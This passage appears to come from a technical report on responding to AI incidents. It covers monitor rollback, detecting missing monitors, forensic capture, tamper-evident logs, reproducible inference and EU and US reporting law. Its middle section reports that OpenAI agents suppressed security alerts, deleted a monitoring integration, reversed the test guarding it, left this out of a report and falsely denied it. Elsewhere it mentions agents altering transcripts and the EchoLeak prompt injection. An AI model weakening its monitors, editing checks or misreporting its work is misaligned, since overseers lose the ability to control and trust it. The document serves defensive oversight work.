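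| Choice | Wrong blocks before the fault ends | Time without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it, then repair it | 600 | About 90 minutes |
| Leave it blocking until the fix is ready | 27,000 | None |
| Turn off blocking, keep recording, repair it | Perhaps 50, if the change takes 10 seconds | None, but it can't stop anything for 90 minutes |

In 90 minutes, the service handles 540,000 requests. If one in a million involves real misuse of a credential, the chance of at least one such case is about 42%. Removing the monitor would avoid over 26,000 wrong blocks, but any misuse during that time would go unseen. Turning off only the blocking has nearly the same benefit, and an investigator would at least have a record of the misuse. That makes it better than full removal, unless running the monitor is itself damaging the system.

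The figures in the example favour a quick rollback partly because the forward fix is slow and certain to work. A real fix, written under pressure, may contain a new fault. Engineers can also roll back without first understanding the problem. OpenAI, for example, could restore the earlier GPT-4o without knowing which change had caused the flattery.

A forward fix is the better choice when the old version has a known security hole that attackers are using, or when the new version has created data the old one can't represent. It is the only choice when no earlier version is safe. OpenAI was roughly in that position with its long-horizon model in July. The failures came from the model's own persistence, so no earlier state of the deployment would have kept the model useful. The company paused access and built a forward fix without the pressure of a running service.

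### Keeping a trusted version ready

Rollback is fastest when the older version never stopped running. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for control systems that engineers had to upgrade during operation. It has a simple, verified controller, a newer controller that performs better but is less trusted, and a decision module that chooses between them. The newer controller normally runs the machine, but the module switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover.

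The group's standard demonstration was a rod balanced upright on a moving cart. For systems like this, engineers can calculate a set of recoverable states from the simple controller's behaviour. It has the form

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1

where *x* is a list of measurements, such as the rod's angle and speed, and *P* is a table of numbers that sets how much each one counts. In a simplified case with angle θ in degrees and speed ω in degrees per second, the condition might be

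(θ/10)² + (ω/20)² ≤ 1

At 6 degrees and 12 degrees per second, the left side is 0.72, and the new controller can continue. At 8 degrees and 14 degrees per second, it is 1.13, and the simple controller may no longer be able to save the rod. The module therefore has to switch somewhat before the value reaches 1.

In the hypothetical case, the trusted controller corresponds to the crude rule that limits the sandbox to the two databases its task needs, and the new controller corresponds to the credential monitor. A small decision module could apply the crude rule whenever the monitor crashes, responds too slowly or blocks an unusual share of requests. The agent would then stay protected throughout a withdrawal.

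The analogy has two weaknesses. First, nobody has an equation for the states from which an AI agent's mistakes are recoverable. A rough substitute is to treat every irreversible action as the boundary and let it through only if both the rule and the monitor allow it. Second, a controller for the rod can take over at any moment because it needs only current measurements, but a monitor that judges events by earlier ones has to keep receiving events while it stands by, or its state will be out of date. A simple rule avoids this problem because it needs no history, which is a good reason to prefer one as the fallback.

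### Monitors that OpenAI's agents weakened

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its monitoring during routine engineering work. Neither agent had authority to withdraw a monitor, and nobody had asked for one to be withdrawn.

On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack into test tasks, and told it not to post messages there. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that 82 messages later, while repairing a fault in the process, the agent extended that instruction to automatic alerts for the security team. It had delegated the repair to a subagent, which advised against suppressing the alerts but then suppressed them on the first agent's orders. The monitor kept running and stored its findings, but nobody received the alerts.

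In the 6 October case, a developer asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to make code match a reference version that had no monitor. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. According to Help Net Security, the agent weakened that requirement when it delegated the work to a subagent, and both then read the weaker version as permission. They removed the monitoring integration and reversed the test that was supposed to guarantee it. The agent's report on the finished work did not mention these changes.

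Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that when the developer asked directly, the agent said it hadn't deleted the monitor *in operation*. The agent might have been trying to draw a narrow distinction between live software and code under development, but OpenAI classified the statement as false.

OpenAI detected each case on the day it happened. It did not give either case its highest severity rating, and its systems did not automatically stop either run. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that the incidents were internal and that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

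The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company's explanation that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. This describes the agents' justification but doesn't explain why two different models, both of which had considered keeping the safeguard, settled on an interpretation that allowed them to weaken it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be a harmless kind of over-persistence, in which a model pushes too hard to finish its task. Over-persistence fits the removal better than the denial, since the task was already finished when the developer asked.

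OpenAI acknowledges that it has no satisfying explanation and hasn't ruled out that its models tend to look for reasons to avoid monitoring. It plans to rerun the agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and to compare paired test tasks. It also plans to examine the models' internal activations, which matters because an agent's written reasoning may be incomplete. SMARTmania notes that OpenAI had described Astra's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

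Nearly everything known about these cases comes from OpenAI, and two detected cases can't show how many others it missed. Outside assessment has begun, but it may not settle how many there were. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, whereas these incidents happened in internal coding work.

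### Noticing that a monitor has gone

Engineers usually detect a missing monitor with a *heartbeat*, a short signal the monitor sends at regular intervals to a separate system. If the monitor sends one every 10 seconds and the other system raises an alarm after three missed signals, engineers learn of a crash in about half a minute. An agent can make several tool calls in that time, so for risky actions the harness can check the age of the last heartbeat itself and block the action if the heartbeat is too old.

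A heartbeat shows only that the monitor's process is alive. It would have looked normal on 3 October, because the monitor was working and only its alerts had stopped. A planted test event can reveal this kind of fault if the test covers the whole path. The test event, a simulated misuse of a fake password, must produce an alert where the security team would see a real one, and a separate system must raise an alarm if that alert doesn't arrive. With hourly tests, a broken path stays hidden for up to an hour, and for half an hour on average.

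The case of 6 October calls for something else, because code that never included a monitor sends no heartbeats to miss. OpenAI has also found several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring off. The agent was still under watch, but the software it had launched wasn't. To find such gaps, engineers need an *inventory* of expected monitors:

missing = (running workloads that require a monitor) − (workloads with a working monitor)

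The first list has to come from the system that starts the workloads. If engineers compile it from the monitors' own registrations, an unmonitored deployment appears on neither list. They also need to record every exemption. SMARTmania reports that it is easier to run OpenAI's evaluations without monitoring than Codex, because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. A missing monitor on such an evaluation may be legitimate. OpenAI now plans to require a written case that monitoring is adequate for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate workloads that fall short. Mynavi News reports that this was still in development.

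Engineers can also watch for a drop in the number of records. In November 2025, OpenAI split one service into several smaller ones, and a missing setting in one of the new services caused it to drop audit log entries, including some for new access keys and deleted users. A second fault had disrupted monitoring of the log, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in volume. It learned of the gap from customers on 19 February 2026. It then fixed the cause in under two and a half hours, but it couldn't recover who had carried out the missing actions.

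OpenAI now checks for unexpected drops in each type of event separately. This is sensible, since a rare type can vanish without much effect on the total, but rare types also take longer to check. If events arrive independently at an average rate λ, the chance that none arrives during a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). To keep the chance of a false alarm at ε, engineers have to wait for a silence of

*t* = ln(1/ε) / λ

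With ε = 0.001, that is about three and a half minutes for a type that normally occurs 120 times an hour, and about three and a half days for one that occurs twice a day. Using planted events is much faster for the rare types.

All these checks fail if the monitored agent can edit them. On 6 October, the test that guaranteed monitoring was in the code that the agent was changing. Monitors should therefore be removable only from a system in which the agent has no account. SMARTmania describes such an arrangement for Codex, whose monitoring runs outside the agent's reach, in the service that handles requests to the model. Withholding permission works even if nobody recognises an attempt to disable monitoring, whereas OpenAI's new instructions to its reviewing agent work only if that agent recognises the attempt.

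Holding these rights outside the system slows legitimate withdrawals, and the person who holds them may be asleep when the monitor starts to block a payment database. Engineers need an emergency route that still works when other parts of the service are down. Cloudflare put the same need on its repair list after the December outage. Each use of the emergency route should raise an alert.

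## What to record so that an incident can be reconstructed

Saving a monitor's state before removing it preserves only part of the incident context. The rest has to come from logs set up earlier or from memory that the next change may overwrite. Before changing a running system, engineers need to know which data to copy and which they can leave because an investigator can recompute it.

### Which evidence disappears first

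The standard rule in digital forensics is to collect evidence from a computer in *order of volatility*, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) recommends this order and gives an example that begins with the processor's registers and caches, continues with memory, temporary files and disks, and ends with archives. It also advises administrators to finish collecting before shutting a machine down, and to leave the analysis until later.

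The current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is broader. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced a 2012 guide. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, under which organisations should collect incident data and preserve its integrity and provenance.

The table applies the order of volatility to an AI service. The survival times are rough estimates.

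| Evidence | What erases it | Likely survival | Can an investigator rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | The next calculation | Milliseconds | Usually, from the tokens and exact weights |
| KV cache | Other requests that need the space, a weight update or a restart | Seconds to hours | Usually, from the tokens and exact weights |
| Monitor state | A restart or careless replacement | As long as the process runs | Only from a complete log of events |
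| Memory of the harness and the agent's scripts | The end of the process | Minutes to hours | Rarely |
| Sandbox disk | Deletion after the task | Hours to days | Only the standard tools and saved code |
| Transcript | The service's deletion date | Days to months | No |
| Configuration and policy text | The next edit | Days to months | Only from a version history |
| Weights and adapters | Someone clearing out old versions | Months | No |

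Engineers who strictly followed the order of volatility would save the contents of GPU memory first, where the data is largest and easiest to rebuild. A server can rebuild even a 33 GB KV cache in about 10 seconds. The credential monitor's list takes up a few kilobytes, and some of its entries may exist nowhere else. It therefore makes sense to follow the order but leave anything that can be recomputed until the rest is saved.

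Recomputing the memory's contents is not enough when the server itself may have malfunctioned. If a weight transfer failed halfway or the cache held entries from an older model, recomputation shows only what the memory should have contained. The engineers then have to copy the GPU's memory before they restart anything.

### What belongs in the record

Ezell and colleagues link each item on their list to the causes it can help test. They divide causes into faults in the system, such as its training or system prompt; problems in the context, such as the task, tools and information; and errors in how the agent handled what it had. The model's reasoning and actions are relevant to all three, but a record of the web pages it read is relevant only to the context.

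Besides the transcript and the versions in force, they ask developers to keep:

- the inputs and outputs of each part of the harness, such as its filters, so that an investigator can find the part that failed
- a change log for each model version, covering its training data, training methods and any changes to the harness
- the version of each tool, the instructions the agent received for it and the errors it returned
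- how the agent gained access to the tool, for example with the user's password or through an account it created itself.

Ezell and colleagues show what happens without such records using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. A developer would probably repair the two faults differently. To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts it led to and the model's reasoning.

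Because monitors can be added while the system is running, an investigator also needs the number of the first event each monitor judged. It is too early to tell which items investigators will use most. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and warns that collecting information doesn't reduce risk by itself.

### A log entry with a version stamp

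The table shows what a full log entry could contain for the login at hour seven in the hypothetical case. The credential monitor, which was started late, wrongly allows this login. The hashes identify the files in use.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Event | 8,412 in session 7f3c |
| Time | 16:04:31.220 UTC; this machine's clock is 12 milliseconds slow |
| Action | Log in to database "ledger-2" with credential 9b41 |
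| Verdict | Allow; credential not on the list |
| Monitor | Credential monitor 1.0; hashes of its code and rules |
| Monitor state | Empty list; monitoring since event 7,100 |
| If the monitor doesn't reply | Block (fail-closed) |
| Model | Hash of the weights; no adapter or steering vector |
| Instructions | Hashes of the system prompt and tool descriptions |
| Context | Summary 3 in place of events 1–5,000, then the original text |
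| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, seed 42 |
| Harness and sandbox | Hashes of both software packages |
| Server | Copy 117; inference server version; GPU type; four GPUs; 16-bit numbers; deterministic mode off |

Suppose the engineers replace the monitor the next day with version 2.0, which fills its list by replaying the log. A week later, an investigator finds the login and runs it through the current monitor, which blocks it. The log still shows that the credential monitor allowed it.

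Without the version stamp, the investigator can't explain the verdict, because the old monitor may have had a weaker rule, an incomplete list or a fault, or someone may have altered the log. With the stamp, the investigator can quickly find that version 1.0 started at event 7,100, hours after the agent read the password, and that its list was empty. The investigator can confirm this explanation by running version 1.0 with an empty list, if someone kept a copy.

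Most of these fields change only when the engineers deploy something, so the service can store each combination of versions once and put its hash in each log entry. At 100 requests a second, a kilobyte of settings per entry takes up 8.6 GB a day, while a 32-byte hash takes up less than 0.3 GB. The monitor's state, the context and the seed have to stay in the entry because they change with each event.

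Each component should calculate its own hashes from the files it has loaded. If the release system supplies the version number instead, the log records what the engineers intended to run, and entries from a server that missed the update will show the wrong version.

### Why a service can't keep everything

A complete record would include the model's activations, but they take up far too much space. For a model with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 (the number of values each layer passes on per token), at 2 bytes per value, one activation vector per layer takes

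8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB for every token. An agent's 100,000 tokens of context would take 131 GB. If each of the 200 server copies processed 2,000 tokens a second, the service would have to store 524 GB a second, or about 45 million GB a day.

The tokens take about 4 bytes each, so the same 100,000 tokens fit in 400 kilobytes. Tokens and weights determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences, so an investigator who has both can recalculate the activations later for only the relevant layers and minutes.

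This works only if the service keeps everything else that affected the calculation, including adapters, steering vectors and any images the model received. Twenty old versions of a 140 GB model take up 2.8 TB, far less than a day of activations. If the weights changed mid-answer and the server kept its old cache, the investigator has to process each stretch of the answer with the weights that produced it, so the log has to record the token at which the weights changed.

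Saving a few activations is sometimes worthwhile. If a probe raised the alert, the investigator can then examine the values it read instead of relying on a recalculation. Activations from one layer take 16 kilobytes per token, so saving them for the 2,000 tokens before an alert takes 33 MB.

### How closely a rerun matches the original

An investigator can recompute the activations by running the model on the recorded tokens, including the tokens the model generated. The text is then the same as in the original run, and only the model's internal values can differ. If the model instead generates a new answer from the original prompt alone, the text may differ too, even with the same weights, settings and seed.

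The differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The order depends partly on how many requests the GPU is processing together, because different orders are faster for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so an agent's output can depend on how many other customers were using the server at the time. An investigator cannot recreate those conditions from the agent's transcript.

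Thinking Machines Lab argues that the calculations in a typical language model give the same result every time, apart from the effect of processing requests together. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception on one type of GPU, where the default attention software gave varying results even when a request ran alone. In one run, the score of a candidate for the 280th token changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidates and changed the rest of the answer.

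In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such differences spread. They ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter model, then repeated them under normal load and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, the two answers usually had almost nothing in common, because each token depends on the ones before it.

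This difference can change what an agent does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 questions that required a tool call and found two in which the call changed because different requests shared the batch. That is about 1%, but an agent may make hundreds of calls. If each call had an independent 1% chance of changing, the chance that all 200 calls in a run would match is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A rerun in which the agent behaves well therefore isn't evidence that the log is wrong.

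#### What deterministic inference has achieved

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released *batch-invariant* versions of the main inference calculations, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that Thinking Machines' original version slowed inference by 61.5%. SGLang's own version slowed it by about 34% on average with its two faster attention programs. LMSYS recommended SGLang's version mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

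The slowdown can be larger under other conditions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-invariant calculations reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. The paper's alternative, also called CoRun, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, which keeps the order of additions constant. In one test with 32 requests, generating the next token took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant calculations and 32.6 with CoRun.

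If a service needs exact repeatability for only a few agents, batch invariance slows the other requests unnecessarily. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and only one needed it, the whole batch slowed from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. Their system instead generates tokens at full speed, then checks only the selected requests, in fixed-size groups of tokens. If a token differs from the reference calculation, the system resumes from the last one that matched. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

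BlockLock also protects selected requests by keeping their position and the batch size fixed. One version added only 0.5–0.8% to response times compared with ordinary batches in PyTorch, a general machine-learning toolkit. This is promising, but the comparison was not with a busy commercial server. The guarantee also ends if the operator changes the batch size.

These methods don't remove every difference. In a test that closely resembles an investigation, Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, 2026) generated an answer, gave the recorded tokens to a separate copy of the server and checked whether the model's next-token scores were identical bit for bit.

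| Server and mode | Identical scores, Llama3.1-8B | Identical scores, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 53 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 384 of 384 | 5 or 192 of 384, depending on the attention software |
| Vosti | 384 of 384 | 384 of 384 |

The team designed its own server, Vosti, around a mathematical proof that scheduling and caching can't change the result. Vosti passed all 5,488 of the team's comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as still in beta and lists the models the project has tested it on, which don't include Gemma3-4B.

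Most investigations don't need a recalculated score to match the original bit for bit. If a probe scored 0.97 and the recalculation gives 0.969, nothing important has changed. But small differences matter near a threshold. If the alarm is set at 0.9, an original score of 0.9003 raises it and a recalculated score of 0.8998 doesn't. The log should contain the score as well as the verdict, so that an investigator can see when a score was close to the threshold.

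The version stamp must also cover everything that affects rounding. CoRun guarantees the same output only with the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* confirms that changing the number of GPUs sharing a model can change its output. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that in deterministic mode the server uses a seed of 42 if the request doesn't specify one, so the log should also record the seed the server used.

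For most agents, a log of tokens, scores and versions is probably enough. Exact repeatability seems worth the overhead for a small number of high-risk agents, but the operator has to turn it on before the incident. If it is turned on afterwards, the reruns will match each other but may not match the original run.

### Rolling buffers and retroactive traces

Some details are too bulky to store permanently but useful for a few minutes after something goes wrong. The system can keep them in a *rolling buffer*, a fixed amount of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. When a monitor raises an alert, the system saves the buffer's contents before they are overwritten.

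A kernel sensor that records 5,000 events a second at 200 bytes each produces 1 MB a second, so a 600 MB buffer holds the last ten minutes. The buffer has to cover more time than the slowest monitor takes to raise an alert. If a reviewer model checks the agent every 30 minutes, a ten-minute buffer will often have overwritten the evidence by the time the alert arrives. A 40-minute buffer takes 2.4 GB, which is still practical.

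Saving one machine's buffer isn't enough when a request passes through many machines. Ordinary tracing systems record a random sample of requests, often 1% or fewer, so they miss most rare failures. They can instead send every trace to a central store and discard the uninteresting ones later, but this is expensive.

Hindsight, a tracing system that Lei Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, avoids this choice. Every machine writes detailed traces to its own buffer and records which other machines each request visited. When a machine detects a problem, such as an error or an unusually slow reply, Hindsight follows those records to the other machines and collects the traces for that request. The team reported that generating the trace data took only nanoseconds and that the system could handle millions of requests a second.

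These measurements come from ordinary distributed services. A web request usually finishes long before the buffers fill up, while an agent's task can last ten hours. In the hypothetical case, no buffer of practical size would still hold the record of the agent reading the password at hour two. The permanent transcript therefore has to cover the whole task, and a system like Hindsight can add low-level detail about the task's last minutes. Such a system also retrieves data only when something triggers it, so misconduct that no monitor detects leaves no detailed trace.

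### Copies of processes, GPUs and disks

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a running program that includes its memory and open files. On Linux, the tool CRIU can freeze a group of processes, write their state to disk and let them continue. Kubernetes, which manages containers, introduced a similar feature in 2022 specifically for forensic work. It copies a running container so that an investigator can examine the copy elsewhere.

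The length of the pause depends mainly on how much memory is in use and how fast the disk writes. If the harness and the agent's scripts use 4 GB and the disk writes 2 GB a second, the pause is about 2 seconds. An agent that waits longer than that for most model replies will hardly be affected. But connections to other computers may time out during a long pause, so a database transfer should finish first unless the transfer is doing harm.

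GPU checkpoints take longer. NVIDIA's tool waits for the GPU to finish its current work, copies the GPU's memory to the computer's main memory and releases the GPU. CRIU can then save everything together. With 80 GB of GPU memory, a connection that carries 25 GB a second and the same disk, this takes

80 / 25 + 80 / 2 ≈ 43 seconds

These speeds are assumptions, but the result suggests that GPU checkpoints should be rare. Every customer on that server copy has to wait during a checkpoint, and most of the saved data is usually model weights that the company already has in a file.

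The sandbox's disk is easier to copy. A container consists of a read-only package and a separate layer of changes, so saving the changes and the package's hash is enough to restore all visible files. Alternatively, a *snapshot* preserves the whole disk as it was at one moment. Creating one typically takes about a second, because the system copies old data only when something is about to overwrite it.

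A snapshot of the whole disk can also preserve parts of deleted files, which a copy of the visible files leaves out. Brezinski and Killalea therefore recommend making a bit-level copy, then a second copy for the analysis so that the first stays untouched. The engineers should freeze the processes before copying the disk. Otherwise the copies of memory and disk will come from different moments, and an investigator may find a script in memory with no matching file on disk.

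### Protecting the log from the agent

A detailed log isn't much use if the agent can edit it, and agents had altered some of the transcripts from July 2026. The most important protection is to write the log outside the monitored process. The harness sends each event to a separate log service before carrying out the tool call. The agent has no account on that service, and the harness's account can add entries but can't change or delete them. Many storage services offer this kind of *append-only* storage, where even an administrator can't delete a file before a chosen date.

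A *hash chain* makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* is a hash function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. If someone deletes the record of the password read at event 120, *h*₁₂₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. Hashing a short entry takes microseconds.

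An attacker with full control of the log can still recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end. To make such tampering detectable, the log service can send its latest hash to an independent system every minute. The attacker can then change at most the last minute of entries without causing a mismatch. In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed another way to protect logs on machines that an attacker might take over. The machine signs each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to make the next one, and deletes the old key. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key, which can't be used to forge the morning's entries.

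None of this shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. An agent that controls the harness can send a false event, and the chain will preserve it. Independent records help because the agent would also have to get false data into the kernel sensor's records and the network's logs.

Copies made after an incident need similar care. Brezinski and Killalea warn administrators not to trust programs on the affected machine, because an intruder may have changed them. An agent with administrator rights in its sandbox could likewise replace the command that lists running processes. The engineers should therefore copy the sandbox from the machine that hosts it. They should also record a hash of each copy and its *chain of custody*, the record of who has handled it.

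### The privacy objection

A record detailed enough for an investigator also contains customers' code, private messages and passwords. If a company keeps all of it indefinitely, a single break-in could do more damage than most of the incidents the record is meant to explain. Customers may also reasonably object that they didn't agree to have their conversations stored in case an agent misbehaves.

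Restricting access to the log partly solves this problem. Brezinski and Killalea say that evidence should not become available to people who wouldn't normally see the information in it, and that unauthorised access to the archive should be detectable. The monitor can also leave some data out of the log. In the entry above, it identifies the password by a short code, 9b41, which it calculates from the password and a secret key. An investigator can see that the agent used the same password twice without learning the password. An ordinary hash would be less safe, because an attacker could calculate the hashes of likely passwords and compare them with the one in the log.

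Keeping logs for only a short time by default reduces how much a thief can take. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. They recommend that companies similarly delete complete logs after a default period unless an investigation needs them, and suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases. When someone opens an incident, a *hold* stops deletion for the affected sessions.

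A hold can't bring back what the company has already deleted, however. OpenAI learned in February 2026 of a gap in its audit log that had begun in November. With 30-day retention, any transcripts from the first two months would have been gone. A company can reduce this problem by deleting the content after 30 days but keeping the version stamps, verdicts and hashes for a year. An investigator could then establish which monitor checked a login and what its verdict was, but not the agent's reasoning. These records still reveal when and how a customer uses the service, so they need protection too.

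The log service can delete a session without breaking the hash chain if it encrypts each session with a separate key and calculates the chain from the encrypted entries. Destroying a session's key makes that session unreadable but doesn't change the encrypted entries.

Some customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but note that strict conditions for such contracts could reduce misuse. The customer could also keep the encrypted log and leave only the hashes with the provider. After an incident, the customer could choose to share the log, and the hashes would show whether anyone had changed it.

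### A capture sequence

The engineers can run the following sequence before they change any monitor or patch. It applies Brezinski and Killalea's advice to an AI service, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. Brezinski and Killalea advise automating such procedures where possible and practising them in advance, since people make mistakes in a crisis.

1. Place a hold on the affected sessions and on every version of the model, monitors, policies and settings that those sessions used. This takes seconds and stops automatic deletion.
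2. Save the rolling buffers on all the machines involved, because they continue to overwrite themselves.
3. Hold the agent at its next tool call. If it is doing harm now, freeze its processes immediately, then cut off their network connections. Brezinski and Killalea warn that some programs erase evidence when they lose their connection, and a frozen program can't do that.
4. Save each monitor's state, its unsent alerts and the number of the last event it judged.
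5. Checkpoint the harness and the agent's scripts, and take a snapshot of the sandbox's disk before anything resumes.
6. Save the exact tokens of the agent's current prompt, along with the original transcript and any summaries that replaced parts of it.
7. Record the version stamp of every component and each machine's clock error. Check that the stored weights, adapters and policy texts match their hashes.
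8. Copy GPU memory only if the server itself may be at fault.
9. Calculate a hash of everything collected, store the hashes in the append-only log and make a second copy for analysis. Note who did each step and when.
10. Load the saved monitor on a separate machine and give it a few recorded events. If it doesn't reproduce its earlier verdicts, something is missing, and the engineers can still go back for it.

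For the agent in the hypothetical case, steps 4 and 5 would take about 3 seconds at the speeds assumed above. The other steps can mostly run while the agent waits or works. If a faulty monitor is crashing the machines and there is no time for all ten steps, the engineers should do steps 1, 2 and 4, since the change is most likely to destroy the evidence in monitor state and buffers.

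## Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

The capture sequence helps only if someone runs it before the repair, and in an emergency the repair usually seems more important. Engineers contain an incident by immediately stopping programs, deleting accounts and rebuilding machines, but investigators need the system left as it was. In the hypothetical case, rebuilding the agent's sandbox would stop the leak of the database password, but it would also erase the script that sent the password and perhaps the only sign of what started the leak.

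Engineers also need the evidence for the repair, because if they don't know why an agent misbehaved, they can easily fix the wrong part, restart the system and run into the same problem again. OpenAI did roughly this in July 2026, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. European law now has a rule about altering a system after an incident, but it doesn't cover internal tests like OpenAI's.

### The EU rule on altering a system

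The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

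Paragraph 6 requires a provider that has reported an incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

This duty to notify is much weaker than a freeze, because the provider doesn't need permission or have to wait for a reply. The wording restricts investigations and doesn't mention containment, so an engineer can probably cut a system's network connection to stop the harm without notifying anyone first. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft guidance more broadly, as a ban on making changes during the investigation that could affect the analysis without informing the authorities. On that reading, an emergency patch might also need a notice. A notice takes minutes to send,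 so the cautious course is to send one before any change that can wait that long.

The paragraph restricts only the investigation that follows the report, and the report may come up to 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. A provider could therefore argue that it was free to rebuild everything on the first day. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes that argument harder to make, because it lists early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability among the aims of reporting, and wiping the system before reporting would defeat both.

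Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A company could probably meet these duties without storing monitor state or a version stamp for each entry, so a lawful log may still not contain enough information to explain a verdict.

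A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products such as medical devices, it moved them to 2 August 2028, as the trade association Leaseurope reports. The postponement covers the three articles on logs. Article 73, which contains the duty to report, is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. If that is right, the duty to report began 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that a report would draw on, though the reporting duty may have little practical effect until the other high-risk rules apply.

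Internal testing is mostly outside these rules. Article 73 covers systems "placed on the Union market", and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. The coding agent in the hypothetical case is on the market but probably isn't high-risk, so Article 73 is unlikely to cover it either.

### Duties for developers of the most capable models

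Other rules apply to a model's developer regardless of how customers use the model. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The code's deadlines for a first report are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also keep their incident records for at least five years.

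California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

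New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours. After amendments, it follows California's law closely.

| Rule | First report due | Does it reach internal testing? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, except for tests in real-world conditions | Inform authorities before an investigation alters the system |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | None | No | Keep logs for at least six months |
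| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Partly; it covers a model's whole life cycle | Keep incident records for at least five years |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Yes, for some incidents | No rule on altering the system |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably, for similar incidents | No known rule on altering the system |

It is less certain whether the European code covers a research model that its developer never intends to release, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

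### A repair that lasted two days

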